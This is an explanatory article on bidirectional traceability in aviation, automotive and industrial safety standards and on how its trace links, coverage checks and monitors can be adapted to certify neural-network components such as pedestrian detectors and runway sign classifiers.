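# Bidirectional Traceability in Safety Engineering and Its Use for Machine Learning

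## What bidirectional traceability is and how safety standards use it

Bidirectional traceability is a record-keeping practice in safety engineering. Engineers link each hazard of a system to the requirements that control it, and those requirements to the design, code and tests, so that anyone can follow the links from a hazard to a test result and back. The main safety standards for software all require it in some form: DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general. The practice developed around programs that people write from a specification. It fits machine learning poorly because a trained component learns its behaviour from data, and engineers disagree about where the links should go instead.

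### From hazard to test result

A trace link is a recorded connection between two products of development, such as a requirement and a piece of code. In an example from *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018), the link is simply a comment above a function. The comment contains only a requirement's identifier, which an engineer looks up and types in by hand.

The chain starts at a hazard, a condition of the whole system that can lead to harm. A system requirement states what the system must do to control the hazard, and a high-level requirement states what the software must do to meet the system requirement. Engineers divide the software into smaller functions and write low-level requirements for them, detailed enough that a programmer can write the source code without further information. Tests check the code against the requirements, and the test results are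 the last link.

The following example is invented, with all its numbers. A car has a hand-written braking controller, and its developers have recorded these items:

- Hazard H-1: the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path.
- System requirement SYS-4: the car shall brake automatically to avoid hitting a pedestrian ahead.
- High-level requirement HLR-7: the braking software shall command full braking when a collision with a detected pedestrian is imminent.
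- Low-level requirement LLR-31: while the gap is closing, the function shall return 100 (per cent of full braking) if the time to collision, which is distance divided by closing speed, is below 1.2 seconds, and 0 otherwise.
- Low-level requirement LLR-32: if the closing speed is zero or negative, the function shall return 0 without dividing.

A programmer writes this function from them:

```c
int brake_percent(double distance_m, double closing_mps)
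{
    if (closing_mps <= 0.0) return 0;                /* [LLR-32] */
    if (closing_mps < 2.0) return 0;
    if (distance_m / closing_mps < 1.2) return 100;  /* [LLR-31] */
    return 0;                                        /* [LLR-31] */
}
```

Two tests sit just either side of the threshold. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a distance of 11.9 metres gives 1.19 seconds and the function should brake; 12.1 metres gives 1.21 seconds and it should not. The trace table for the function looks like this:

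| High-level requirement | Low-level requirement | Code | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLR-7 | LLR-31 | Threshold check and final return | T-1: 11.9 m at 10 m/s, expect 100 | Pass |
| HLR-7 | LLR-31 | Threshold check and final return | T-2: 12.1 m at 10 m/s, expect 0 | Pass |
| None (design decision) | LLR-32 | Check for a gap that is not closing | T-3: 5 m at 0 m/s, expect 0 | Pass |
| None | None | Low-speed branch (below 2 m/s) | None | None |

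NASA's *SWE-052*, the traceability requirement in the agency's software engineering handbook, describes a matrix of the same kind. The team fills in the columns from left to right as the project advances, and reading leftward from a cell gives the backward trace.

### What each direction catches

Following the links forward, from H-1 towards the results, reveals omissions. If LLR-31 had no code linked to it, that would probably mean somebody forgot to implement it. If it had code but no test, nobody would have checked it. NASA also relies on the links between hazards and requirements, at the top of the chain, to determine which software components are safety-critical.

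Following the links backward, from the code towards the hazard, reveals code that no requirement calls for. The low-speed branch in the example is such a case. A programmer may have added it during trials in a car park to stop the car from jerking. The branch violates LLR-31 and brings back the hazard that the chain is meant to control. With a pedestrian 1.5 metres ahead and a closing speed of 1.5 metres per second, the time to collision is 1.0 second and LLR-31 requires full braking, but the function returns 0.

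NASA calls such an item an "orphan". The project team and the assurance staff have to discuss whether they need it. If they do, they add the missing requirement; otherwise, it makes sense to delete the code. Deletion is harder when the orphan is in software reused from elsewhere. In that case, The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for people who assess products against IEC 61508, also allows a team to disable the unwanted function, isolate it by partitioning, or test extensively for interference.

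Both directions matter after a change. Suppose the developers raise the threshold from 1.2 to 1.5 seconds. The forward links from LLR-31 lead to the threshold check and to tests T-1 and T-2. Those tests no longer fall on either side of the threshold, so the team needs new tests at about 14.9 and 15.1 metres. The backward links from the edited function also lead to LLR-32, which is a reason to rerun T-3 even though its requirement has not changed.

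### A link is a claim

A trace link records someone's belief that one item justifies another, but does not prove that it does. Aravantinos and Diehl describe a trace as tying code to a requirement "without being a structured or formal justification", and consider it valuable partly because making one forces people to think about a justification at all. They also note that DO-178C does not fix the order of work, so a team could write every link at the end of the project. They advise against this, and it would seem to invite rationalisation.

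In this example, the set of links can be complete and the car can still be unsafe. If the programmer had typed 1.0 instead of 1.2, the comment [LLR-31] would look the same, though test T-1 would catch the mistake. But nothing in the table checks whether the threshold itself was well chosen. Suppose that the car slows at 8 metres per second squared from the moment of the command, and that the pedestrian is standing still. From a speed of *v* metres per second, the car needs *v*²/16 metres to stop, and it starts braking when about 1.2*v* metres remain. It therefore stops in time only below 19.2 metres per second, or about 69 kilometres per hour. At 20 metres per second it needs 25 metres and has only 24, so it hits the pedestrian even though all the links from HLR-7 to LLR-31 and on to the tests are in place and all the tests pass.

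Somebody has to judge whether LLR-31 is an adequate version of HLR-7, and the standards give little help. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C for the US Federal Aviation Administration. At Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, high-level requirements must be accurate and consistent, and must comply with and trace to the system requirements. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation in the standard or its supporting material of why meeting those conditions is enough.

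### Structural coverage

A weakness of backward links is that a programmer can attach any identifier to any line. If someone had tagged the low-speed branch [LLR-31], the trace table would have shown no gap. Structural coverage is a check that does not depend on the tags. Engineers run the tests they wrote from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. In the example, T-1, T-2 and T-3 reach three of the four return statements and miss the one in the low-speed branch.

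A gap of this kind can mean that the tests are incomplete, that a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. LDRA's *object code verification*, a page by a vendor of testing tools, quotes DO-178C's aim for the analysis, which is to determine "which code structure was not exercised by the requirements-based test ...". Rapita Systems' *Does DO-178C require object code structural coverage?* (2014) goes further and treats complete coverage by such tests as showing that all the source code traces back to requirements. That is a little too strong, because coverage reveals unrequested code only if no requirements-based test runs it. A superfluous statement at the top of the function would run in every test.

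The source of the tests also matters. A tester who read the code could write a test at 1.5 metres per second, expect 0, and reach full coverage with the fault still in place, while a tester who started from LLR-31 would expect 100 for the same inputs and see the test fail. In *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, a certification specialist, tells Wong that teams should measure coverage with tests of the low-level requirements, because the requirements describe the intended behaviour and the test cases then set the boundaries and values to explore.

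Coverage can be measured at increasing levels of strictness. Statement coverage means that every statement runs at least once. Decision coverage, which is close to what other standards call branch coverage, means that every decision comes out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) means that tests show each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If the controller checked "the gap is closing and the time is below 1.2 seconds" in a single line, two tests could achieve decision coverage. MC/DC would need three: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

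### Derived requirements

Some items correctly have no parent because they are derived requirements, which come from a design decision and not from a higher requirement. For example, LLR-32 exists because the designers chose to compute the time to collision by division, which HLR-7 does not mention, and a program must not divide by zero.

Derived requirements need separate handling because the hazard analysis did not cover them. LLR-32 keeps the brakes off when the car is not closing on a pedestrian. If the speed sensor fails and reports zero, LLR-32 keeps them off even when the car is closing on one. The programmer may not know how often that sensor fails, or whether another part of the car would detect the failure. DO-178C therefore requires software developers to pass derived requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Holloway and Graydon treat this step as essential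 to the standard's argument, because DO-178C itself contains no safety analysis. NASA's handbook adds a rule that the team must justify each requirement that has no direct parent, for instance by linking it to the design decision that produced it.

### How the demand grows with criticality

DO-178C grades software by design assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level E has no objectives. At Level D, high-level requirements must trace to system requirements, and trace data is part of the evidence that the finished program complies with the high-level requirements. The guidance for Level C, as Holloway and Graydon write, "introduces objectives about low-level requirements" and about the source code that developers write from them. Level B includes everything in Level C, and Level A includes everything in Level B,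 so links between low-level requirements and code are required at Levels A to C but not at Level D. The number of objectives rises from 26 at Level D to 62 at Level C, the largest increase between levels, then to 69 at Level B and 71 at Level A.

The higher levels mostly add checks. At Level B, someone other than the author must confirm that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. At Level A, developers must also verify any object code (the machine instructions a compiler produces) that does not trace directly to source statements.

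IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. As The 61508 Association interprets the standard, software safety requirements must be traceable to system requirements at every SIL, and each needs a unique identifier. The association's guidance adds that developers should be able to trace any piece of code or design back to a safety requirement. From SIL 3, links in both directions between system and software safety requirements become "highly recommended", as do forward links from the software design to each module's tests. If tests do not reach the required coverage, developers must record a justifiable reason.

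ISO 26262 assigns safety requirements an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), and its basic traceability rule applies at every ASIL. Each safety requirement needs links to its higher-level source, to whatever implements it at a lower level, and to its verification. The ASIL mainly affects the choice of methods, which the standard's tables mark as recommended or highly recommended for each ASIL.

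| | DO-178C | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, least to most strict | DAL E to A | SIL 1 to 4 | ASIL A to D |
| Basic links | System to high-level requirements, and high-level requirements to tests (from D) | System to software safety requirements (all SILs) | Source, realisation and verification of each safety requirement (all ASILs) |
| Links that stricter grades add | Low-level requirements to high-level requirements and to code (from C) | Two-way requirement links, and design to module tests (highly recommended from SIL 3) | None; methods become stricter |
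| Structural coverage | Statements at C, decisions at B, MC/DC at A | Entry points at SIL 1, statements at SIL 2, branches at SIL 3, MC/DC at SIL 4 | Tables grade the measures by ASIL |

NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* is the company's own account of how one of its development processes meets the standard. The process uses SPARK, a programming language in which developers can write requirements as formal conditions and have a tool prove mathematically that the code satisfies them. All unit requirements need links to the requirements above them, but where a proof exists, NVIDIA drops the unit tests and the links from the requirement to the design and code, arguing that the remaining risk is too small for the links to bring much benefit. This is NVIDIA's argument, not the standard's, but it fits the idea of a link as a claim, since engineers rely on links to code most where they have no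 proof.

### Where a trained network differs

To build a neural network, engineers collect data, typically inputs paired with the outputs they want, such as street images in which people have marked the pedestrians. They choose an architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers of calculation, and a loss function, which measures the error in an output. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the weights, the numerical values inside the network, to reduce that error.

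If the hypothetical car used such a network to detect the pedestrian, programmers would still have written the code that does its calculations, and a few tests might run every line of that code. But the weights would determine whether the car recognised a person, and nobody would have written any of them from a low-level requirement.

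## The view that requirements cannot be traced to learned weights

The braking controller described above acts on a pedestrian that another component, which could be a neural network, has detected. Borg, Englund and Durán considered nearly this case in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), a volume by Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues. They asked whether a car maker that traces the requirement to stop for crossing pedestrians to an image-recognition network must link it to particular parts of the network, or whether the links may stop at the training examples, such as a set of one million images of people crossing. They left the question open but named three places where a link might end: a "safety cage" around the network, a human-interpretable model of it, or the images used to train and test it.

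Some people argue that requirements cannot usefully be traced to a network's weights, because engineers do not write the weights from requirements and reviewers cannot read requirements out of them. They conclude that a learned component should either do jobs where the missing traceability matters little or sit inside conventional code that is traced to requirements.

### Why nobody can write the low-level requirements

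The best argument for this view comes from Aravantinos and Diehl, and it is about the tasks more than the networks. Low-level requirements depend on breaking a function into smaller ones. If engineers could do this for a given task, they could also program it by hand, and would have little reason to train a network. They use networks when they have failed to break the task down. In computer vision, decades of human engineering produced weaker results than networks that learned their own breakdown of the problem.

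Suppose HLR-8 requires the pedestrian detector to report every pedestrian within 40 metres ahead of the car. An engineer who tries to write the next level down might start with a head above a torso above two legs. But a person behind a pram has no visible legs, a child in a hooded coat has no clear head, and a wheelchair user has a different outline. Each exception needs another requirement, which will have exceptions of its own. LLR-31, by contrast, was a division and a comparison. The engineer can state what the detector must achieve and test it on marked images, but cannot write low-level requirements between HLR-8 and the weights, so there are no low-level tests either. The detector cannot be expected to score perfectly on the remaining tests, because tasks of this kind do not have perfect solutions.

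A training program could still produce links automatically by connecting each weight to the images that influenced it most. Aravantinos and Diehl consider this feasible in theory but irrelevant in practice, because when they wrote nobody could interpret the role of a single neuron. A reviewer would see a weight's value and a list of images, but no explanation of how they are connected. Nobody should trust the output of a code generator without further argument either, but an engineer can at least read that output. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore propose links to the data and to the engineers' decisions.

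The argument does not apply when engineers train a network to imitate a function they already have in full, such as a table of collision-avoidance advice, because they can say exactly what the output should be. For perception tasks like pedestrian detection, though, the argument seems hard to refute.

Industry noticed the mismatch early. For cars, Aravantinos and Diehl cite a 2017 analysis by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki of the gap between the methods that ISO 26262 recommends and those that practitioners use. In aviation, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE compared the existing standards for software, hardware and systems with a typical machine-learning project, and published the result as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), usually known as the Statement of Concerns. The committee's later slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*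 (2025), summarise the main gap. In conventional engineering, people design software for others to read and audit, and the source code traces to functional requirements, whereas in machine learning the machine produces the low-level design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs".

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the aerospace industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer list further concerns from the Statement. Gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour, and conventional tests are worse at finding such behaviour when it comes from data. The Statement concluded that traditional assurance methods are not enough on their own. That is weaker than saying nobody can certify a network, and the committee went on to draft a new standard.

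### Why structural coverage loses its meaning

In the hand-written controller, structural coverage exposed the low-speed branch that no requirement called for. The same check does very little for a network. The following code, again invented, calculates one layer:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < units; i++) {
    double s = bias[i];
    for (int j = 0; j < inputs; j++)
        s += weight[i][j] * input[j];
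    output[i] = (s > 0.0) ? s : 0.0;
}
```

Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Any image will run every statement. Almost any image will also give some units a positive sum and others a negative one, so the layer's only decision comes out both ways and a single image achieves decision coverage. Because that decision contains only one condition, the same image also achieves MC/DC, which DO-178C requires only for Level A software.

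Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input covered 100 per cent of a network's code. They conclude that developers can meet the structural coverage objectives for a network but learn little about the network by doing so.

Suppose the detector has learned to ignore people in dark coats. Like the low-speed branch, this behavior fulfills no requirement and reintroduces the same hazard. But no line of code corresponds to it, so a coverage report cannot reveal it as an untested line. If the developers fixed the fault by retraining the network, the code and the coverage figure would not change.

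A developer might instead try to treat the weights as data. DO-178C has a category for files, such as configuration tables, that influence a program's behaviour without changing its code. The developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce. Dmitriev and colleagues think this is practical for a small set of simple parameters but impossible for a large network.

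### What Level D leaves out

Dmitriev and colleagues accept that the links fail and ask where DO-178C requires them. They propose treating the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. The network fits the definition because it is a long list of simple arithmetic operations, from which a programmer can write source code without further information. This repairs the link between the low-level requirements and the code, but the link between the high-level requirements and the network is now the one that fails.

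Level D requires neither that link nor structural coverage. The analysis therefore finds that developers can meet every Level D objective with ordinary methods, as long as they train the network before deployment and it does not keep learning in service.

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel then tried this on a hypothetical runway sign classifier. A camera points ahead while the aircraft taxis, a network finds the signs in the image, and conventional software reads the text on them. In the Level D version, the system only informs the pilot, who can still see the signs and remains in control.

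They used 500 images from a flight simulator, 30 per cent of them for testing, and about 50 real frames from cockpit videos. The network had to detect at least 95 per cent of the signs correctly, and it exceeded 99 per cent on the combined test images. For traceability, they sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements, and reviewers confirmed that every requirement had a test. They concluded that the development process could meet all the Level D objectives.

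The folders are real trace links, and they work in the forward direction, since an empty folder would reveal an untested requirement. The backward direction is much weaker. The test images included objects with text that were not signs, to check whether the network would mistake them for signs, but such a test finds only mistakes that somebody has anticipated. The study is also small, and its tests ran on an ordinary computer, without the aircraft's camera or hardware. It still establishes that Level D does not require the links that a network lacks.

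At least one real product has followed a similar path. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is advisory and graded Level D. The company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the FAA did not relax the normal requirements for that level.

### Two networks at Level C

The difficult objectives apply from Level C upwards. In their Level D study, Dmitriev and colleagues listed several possible remedies, including measuring which neurons the tests activate instead of which lines of code they run. They noted that such measures still need work before anyone can assign them to assurance levels. A more basic difficulty is that an inactive neuron does not correspond to any requirement, so an engineer cannot use it to identify which test is missing.

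Their remedy was a second network. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, the system can warn the crew or brake the aircraft when it is about to pass a holding sign without permission. These functions raise the system to Level C. Different people developed the two networks, with different architectures, in different programming languages, and with training images from different flight simulators. A conventional program called a safety monitor compares the outputs and passes on the first network's output only if both networks detect the same class of sign in roughly the same place.

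Each network draws a box around the sign. The monitor divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and "roughly" means that the result is at least 0.32. Two boxes of equal size that share a fraction *x* of their area have a ratio of *x*/(2 − *x*), so they pass if they share at least about 48 per cent. The team chose this threshold to keep the system's output available more than 95 per cent of the time. That is a target for usefulness, so a safety argument would need a separate reason to think the threshold is strict enough.

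The team analysed 23 objectives that Level C adds or changes. It met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the network model instead of the final code, and relied on the architecture for the other 5. These 5 include the objectives to trace low-level requirements to high-level ones, to report derived requirements to the safety assessment, and to measure how well the tests cover the low-level requirements and the code. Although the trace links are still missing, the team argues that each network now needs to meet only Level D, because a fault in one will usually cause a disagreement that the monitor detects.

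How often a monitor can catch errors by comparing two networks depends on how often the networks fail together. Suppose that each of two pedestrian detectors misses one person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person once in a million. But if the second detector also misses a tenth of the people whom the first one misses, both miss one person in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. In each such case neither detector registers the person, so the monitor finds no disagreement and does nothing.

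Dmitriev and colleagues used two simulators because they recognise shared data as a source of common errors. But both sets of images follow the same written list of conditions: three airports, four kinds of weather, and morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk. The list leaves out night, perhaps deliberately, since the original requirements covered only normal lighting, but any condition omitted by mistake would also be missing from both datasets.

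It is also unclear whether the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would accept the step down from C to D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA allows no reduction in level simply because a learned component is part of a larger system. Using two dissimilar networks and a monitor goes further than that, so the rule may not forbid the reduction, but a developer could not count on approval.

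### Caps on criticality

If the links are unavailable and the substitutes are uncertain, a regulator can refuse to let learned components do the most critical jobs. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will initially accept only applications whose learned components are not at Level A or B. The SAE and EUROCAE committee's draft standard has the same limit. In the version presented in August 2025, developers could not use it if the hazard assessment called for anything above Level C. Publication has slipped from June 2026, the date given in that presentation, to a target of 31 December 2026, according to the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), researchers at the German Aerospace Center, write in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that developers have shown conventional assurance to work up to Level C for selected applications,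 but that standard methods are insufficient above it.

A cap limits how much harm a network can cause by restricting what people may use it for, but it does not change the network. The runway sign classifier is at Level D when it informs a pilot, Level C when it can apply the brakes, and Level A or B when it guides an aircraft with no pilot. The original design used the same network for all three uses, so anything the network learned that nobody asked for is present at every level.

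This policy is reasonable for aviation, where many useful functions are advisory, but it helps less with the pedestrian detector. Hitting a pedestrian is a severe outcome however the developers build the software, and they can lower the criticality of the function only by taking the network out of the braking decision or letting another component overrule it.

### Checks around the network

The other option is the safety cage, in which conventional code monitors the network and limits or replaces its output. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), by a research group whose members include Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA, concluded that such monitors could maintain adequate safety if they could detect and intercept out-of-bounds behaviour quickly enough.

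The monitor is attractive for traceability because an engineer can write low-level requirements for it, link them to code, and measure coverage in the usual way. The pedestrian detector's monitor might check that every reported distance is positive and that no pedestrian moves more than 1 metre between two frames a tenth of a second apart. If the network's output violates either rule, the monitor could slow the car.

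If the network reports an empty road while somebody is standing in it, the output contains no negative distance or sudden movement, so it passes every rule. The monitor can catch outputs that are impossible or very strange, but not ones that are plausible and wrong. To catch those, it would need its own way to detect pedestrians. If engineers could write reliable rules for that, they would not have needed the network, so Aravantinos and Diehl's argument applies to the monitor too.

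A separate sensor helps to some extent. A radar with hand-written software could make the car brake for any solid object in its path. The car would then brake for some of the pedestrians that the network misses, but also for bins and cardboard boxes. It would not brake for a child on the pavement who is about to run out, because the child is not yet in its path.

The other limit is timing, as AVSI's condition implies. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 19 metres per second starts braking 22.8 metres from the pedestrian and needs just under 22.6 metres to stop. If the monitor takes a tenth of a second to override the network, the car travels another 1.9 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian.

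Confinement therefore suits tasks where a simple rule can recognise a dangerous output but no simple rule can produce a good one. It is strongest when engineers have a complete table of correct answers, which nobody has for pedestrian detection. Christensen and colleagues have such a table for simplified collision-avoidance systems, so they store every case the network gets wrong and override its output in those cases.

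### Whether interpretability could supply the links

The most direct reply is that the weights may become readable. Aravantinos and Diehl based their objection on what researchers could interpret at the time, and said that progress in explaining networks might make new kinds of trace possible. Three lines of research are relevant. In feature analysis, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to something recognisable, such as a wheel or a face. In circuit tracing, they follow how such features combine to produce an output. In training-data attribution, they estimate which training examples most affected a given output.

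Attribution gives the kind of link that is easiest to record. For instance, it might show that forty images of people with prams did most to make the detector recognise a particular woman with a pram. An engineer could then link the detection to those images, and the images to HLR-8. But the images' influence does not justify the detection, because ten of them could have had just as much influence if somebody had labelled them wrongly.

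A circuit would be closer to what an assessor wants. Suppose that engineers find a circuit that accounts for 90 per cent of the detector's correct detections, and confirm this by disabling it and showing that those detections disappear. That would be better evidence than a comment above a function, which anyone can write without checking that it is true. But it would not establish backward traceability, which requires every part of the network to trace to a requirement. Engineers can check this for hand-written code by listing every line, crossing off those linked to requirements, and examining the rest. A network has no agreed list of parts to check this way, and the tendency to miss people in dark coats could lie anywhere in the behaviour that the circuit does not explain.

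For this reason, a partial explanation would probably not meet DO-178C's objective that low-level requirements trace to high-level ones. If the network stands in for the low-level requirements, any part of it that nobody can explain may contain derived requirements that nobody has reported to the safety assessment. Dmitriev and colleagues found no equivalent objective in the 2023 edition of EASA's guidance. EASA does ask for explanations that help engineers and certifiers justify a model's behaviour, and Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heat maps and rule extraction as possible methods. Where full insight is not achievable, EASA expects additional safety measures. An assessor working from that guidance could accept a circuit as supporting evidence but would still want the monitor.

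Incomplete explanations are more useful for rejecting a network than for approving one. If feature analysis showed that the detector relied on the painted stripes of a crossing to recognise the people on it, engineers would have good reason to expect the detector to miss people elsewhere. They could act on that without understanding the rest of the network. A test set mostly of crossings might never have revealed the problem.

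## The view that requirements should be traced to data and training

Nobody can explain a network's weights by inspecting them, but people can explain why they chose the training data and settings that produced those weights. Some engineers therefore argue that traceability links should run from the requirements to the data and the training process. European aviation regulators have based much of their draft guidance on this idea. The links give engineers a good record of how a network was made, but much weaker evidence of what it will do.

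### What takes the place of low-level requirements

A programmer writes source code from low-level requirements. A training program produces a model's weights, and it needs the training data, the architecture and what Aravantinos and Diehl call the learning configuration. The configuration includes the loss function, the training settings, the random seeds (the starting points for any random choices) and the software and hardware versions. Together, the data, architecture and configuration should determine the weights uniquely, so Aravantinos and Diehl substitute them for the low-level requirements.

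Engineers still write the code that does the network's calculations, and they can link it to the architecture, but the weights replace the rest of the source code.

| Hand-written software | Learned component |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | High-level requirements, unchanged |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture, learning configuration |
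| Source code | Hand-written calculation code, and weights |
| Tests of high-level requirements | Validation and test images |
| Tests of low-level requirements | None |

Some of the new links are easy to make. Each set of weights needs a link to the exact version of the training data that produced it, which teams can easily lose track of. The images need links to their sources, such as the camera and its calibration. Linking the images to the high-level requirement is much harder.

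### The domain coverage model

Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector have 60,000 training images, each showing one pedestrian. An engineer could link every image to HLR-8, the requirement to report every pedestrian within 40 metres, and every link would be correct. But every image would be linked for the same reason, and the links would not show whether any images were missing.

Aravantinos and Diehl's solution is a domain coverage model, which breaks the operating conditions into parts. Each image links to a part, and each part links to the requirement. In their example, engineers break "urban" down into one-way streets, roundabouts and so on. This can expose a disagreement about the requirement itself, such as whether a motorway inside the city limits counts as urban.

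An invented model for the detector might use four lighting conditions, five distance bands and three degrees of occlusion (how much of the person is hidden). This gives 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 cells, with an average of 1,000 images in each:

| Lighting | Person | 0–8 m | 8–16 m | 16–24 m | 24–32 m | 32–40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Visible | 2,100 | 14,200 | 5,300 | 3,900 | 2,500 |
| Day | Partly hidden | 900 | 2,400 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
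| Day | Mostly hidden | 300 | 700 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Dusk | Visible | 600 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Dusk | Partly hidden | 300 | 400 | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| Dusk | Mostly hidden | 100 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Night, street lights | Visible | 900 | 2,200 | 1,900 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| Night, street lights | Partly hidden | 400 | 700 | 600 | 500 | 300 |
| Night, street lights | Mostly hidden | 100 | 300 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
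| Night, unlit | Visible | 500 | 800 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| Night, unlit | Partly hidden | 100 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Night, unlit | Mostly hidden | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

HLR-8 covers a child standing between parked cars at dusk, but the training data has no images of mostly hidden people at dusk between 16 and 24 metres. This is the equivalent of a requirement with no code. The gap matters because the controller brakes when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds, and at speeds between 48 and 72 kilometres per hour, a stationary pedestrian is then 16 to 24 metres away. The engineers can collect the missing images or exclude the condition from the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the detector is meant to work. They might also decide that the neighbouring cells are similar enough, but they would have to write down why.

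By contrast, the cell for visible people in daylight at 8 to 16 metres is too coarse. It contains 14,200 images, almost a quarter of the total, so linking an image to it hardly explains why that image was included. If the engineers split the cell by clothing, they might find only 200 people in dark coats, which could explain why the detector missed them.

Engineers would find this only if they thought of clothing, and they cannot split the cells by every factor. Ten factors with three values each give 59,049 cells, or about one image per cell. Aravantinos and Diehl warn against having too many or too few cells but leave each project to define those limits. They also accept that engineers may have to adjust the model after seeing the data, which is unusual for a requirement and could tempt a team to define the cells to fit the images it already has.

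### Links from each version to an improvement

The coverage model justifies the data but not the architecture or the learning configuration. Engineers mostly choose these by trial and error, so often the only reason they can give for a choice is that it worked better than the previous one. To record this reason, Aravantinos and Diehl propose that engineers choose one metric, link each version of the network to its score, and link each new version to the score of the version it replaced. If engineers change the metric during the project, they have to recheck the whole chain.

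For example, suppose version 12 of the detector misses 41 of 1,000 pedestrians in the validation images. An engineer doubles the penalty for a miss in the loss function, and version 13 misses 34. The record links the doubled penalty to the seven fewer misses. A reviewer can understand this link without understanding the weights, and can also ask whether the difference might be due to chance.

Luck is harder to rule out if the reviewer cannot see every attempt. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer can hand over only the last trial and present it as the first. They consider making developers start from a catalogue of approved simple networks and add, say, one layer at a time. But a developer could still leave out intermediate versions, and the rule might block good designs because some networks improve only after several new layers.

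A separate test set provides some protection. Developers compare versions on the validation images and use the test images only when they plan no more changes. If they hid twenty failed attempts and kept a lucky one, its score would probably be lower on the test images, which played no part in the choice. This works only if they have not already made changes after seeing the test results.

### The European aviation guidance

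EASA's version of the idea is learning assurance, a set of planned actions to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. It follows a W-shaped process that EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company, developed in a joint project. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the report of a follow-up project.

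Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests coming up the other. A learned component needs two passes down and up. In the first, developers go from requirements to data management and training, then test the trained network. In the second, they convert the network for the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as it should. An independent check of the data and the learning process follows, before the usual verification of the requirements.

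The second issue of EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, turns these steps into numbered objectives. It covers systems that assist people or team up with them. EASA describes it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. Developers must define the operating parameters of the machine-learning constituent (the trained model and its data processing) and trace them to those of the whole system. As in DO-178C, they must also report derived requirements from the learning process to the safety assessment.

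EASA suggests dividing the operating conditions into cells and counting the data points in each, much as in the table above. In provision DM-07-4, it also asks for "unambiguous traceability" from the data sets to the source data, including every intermediate version, and for each operation on the data to be reproducible. If an engineer crops the detector's images and removes the blurred ones, another engineer should be able to produce the same 60,000 images from the camera files. Objective CM-01 adds version control for the data and the tools that transform it.

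Under objective LM-10, developers must verify the trained model against its requirements and confirm that test cases cover all of them. Under LM-16, they must confirm that the verification is complete, including an evaluation that covers "all pairs" of operating parameters. If this means every pairing of values, it is a much weaker condition than testing every cell. Twenty well-chosen test cases could cover every pairing of lighting, distance and occlusion in the detector's table and leave 40 of the 60 cells untested. The empty cell, for mostly hidden people at dusk at 16 to 24 metres, could easily be one of the 40, because tests in other cells would cover each pair of its values.

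The guidance leaves developers to work out much of the method. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) identify a gap in how to define the operating conditions of the system and of its learned component, how to define the networks themselves, and how to trace between them. They propose five sequential steps, with tables for recording the conditions, and apply them to a collision-avoidance system in which networks compress a large table of advice to pilots. The result was more detailed than earlier descriptions of the same application. But they address only seven of EASA's objectives, and say that their framework is not enough for a complete assurance case.

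A further problem is that a developer who buys a network trained by someone else may never see the training data. EASA allows the developer to rely on the supplier's documentation for several learning objectives, but those objectives apply in full if the documentation is inadequate. Aravantinos and Diehl leave the case of pre-trained networks open, because the earlier training may have been unrelated to the final task.

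### From guidance to rules

EASA has started to turn the guidance into regulation. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025, according to a notice from the Czech Civil Aviation Authority. EASA says it responds to the European Union's AI Act and is meant to support the use of AI in aviation more widely. In Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal would require data traceability and independence between data sets. It would also bar systems from learning in service. This would keep the traceability links valid, because a network that changed in flight would no longer match its recorded training data.

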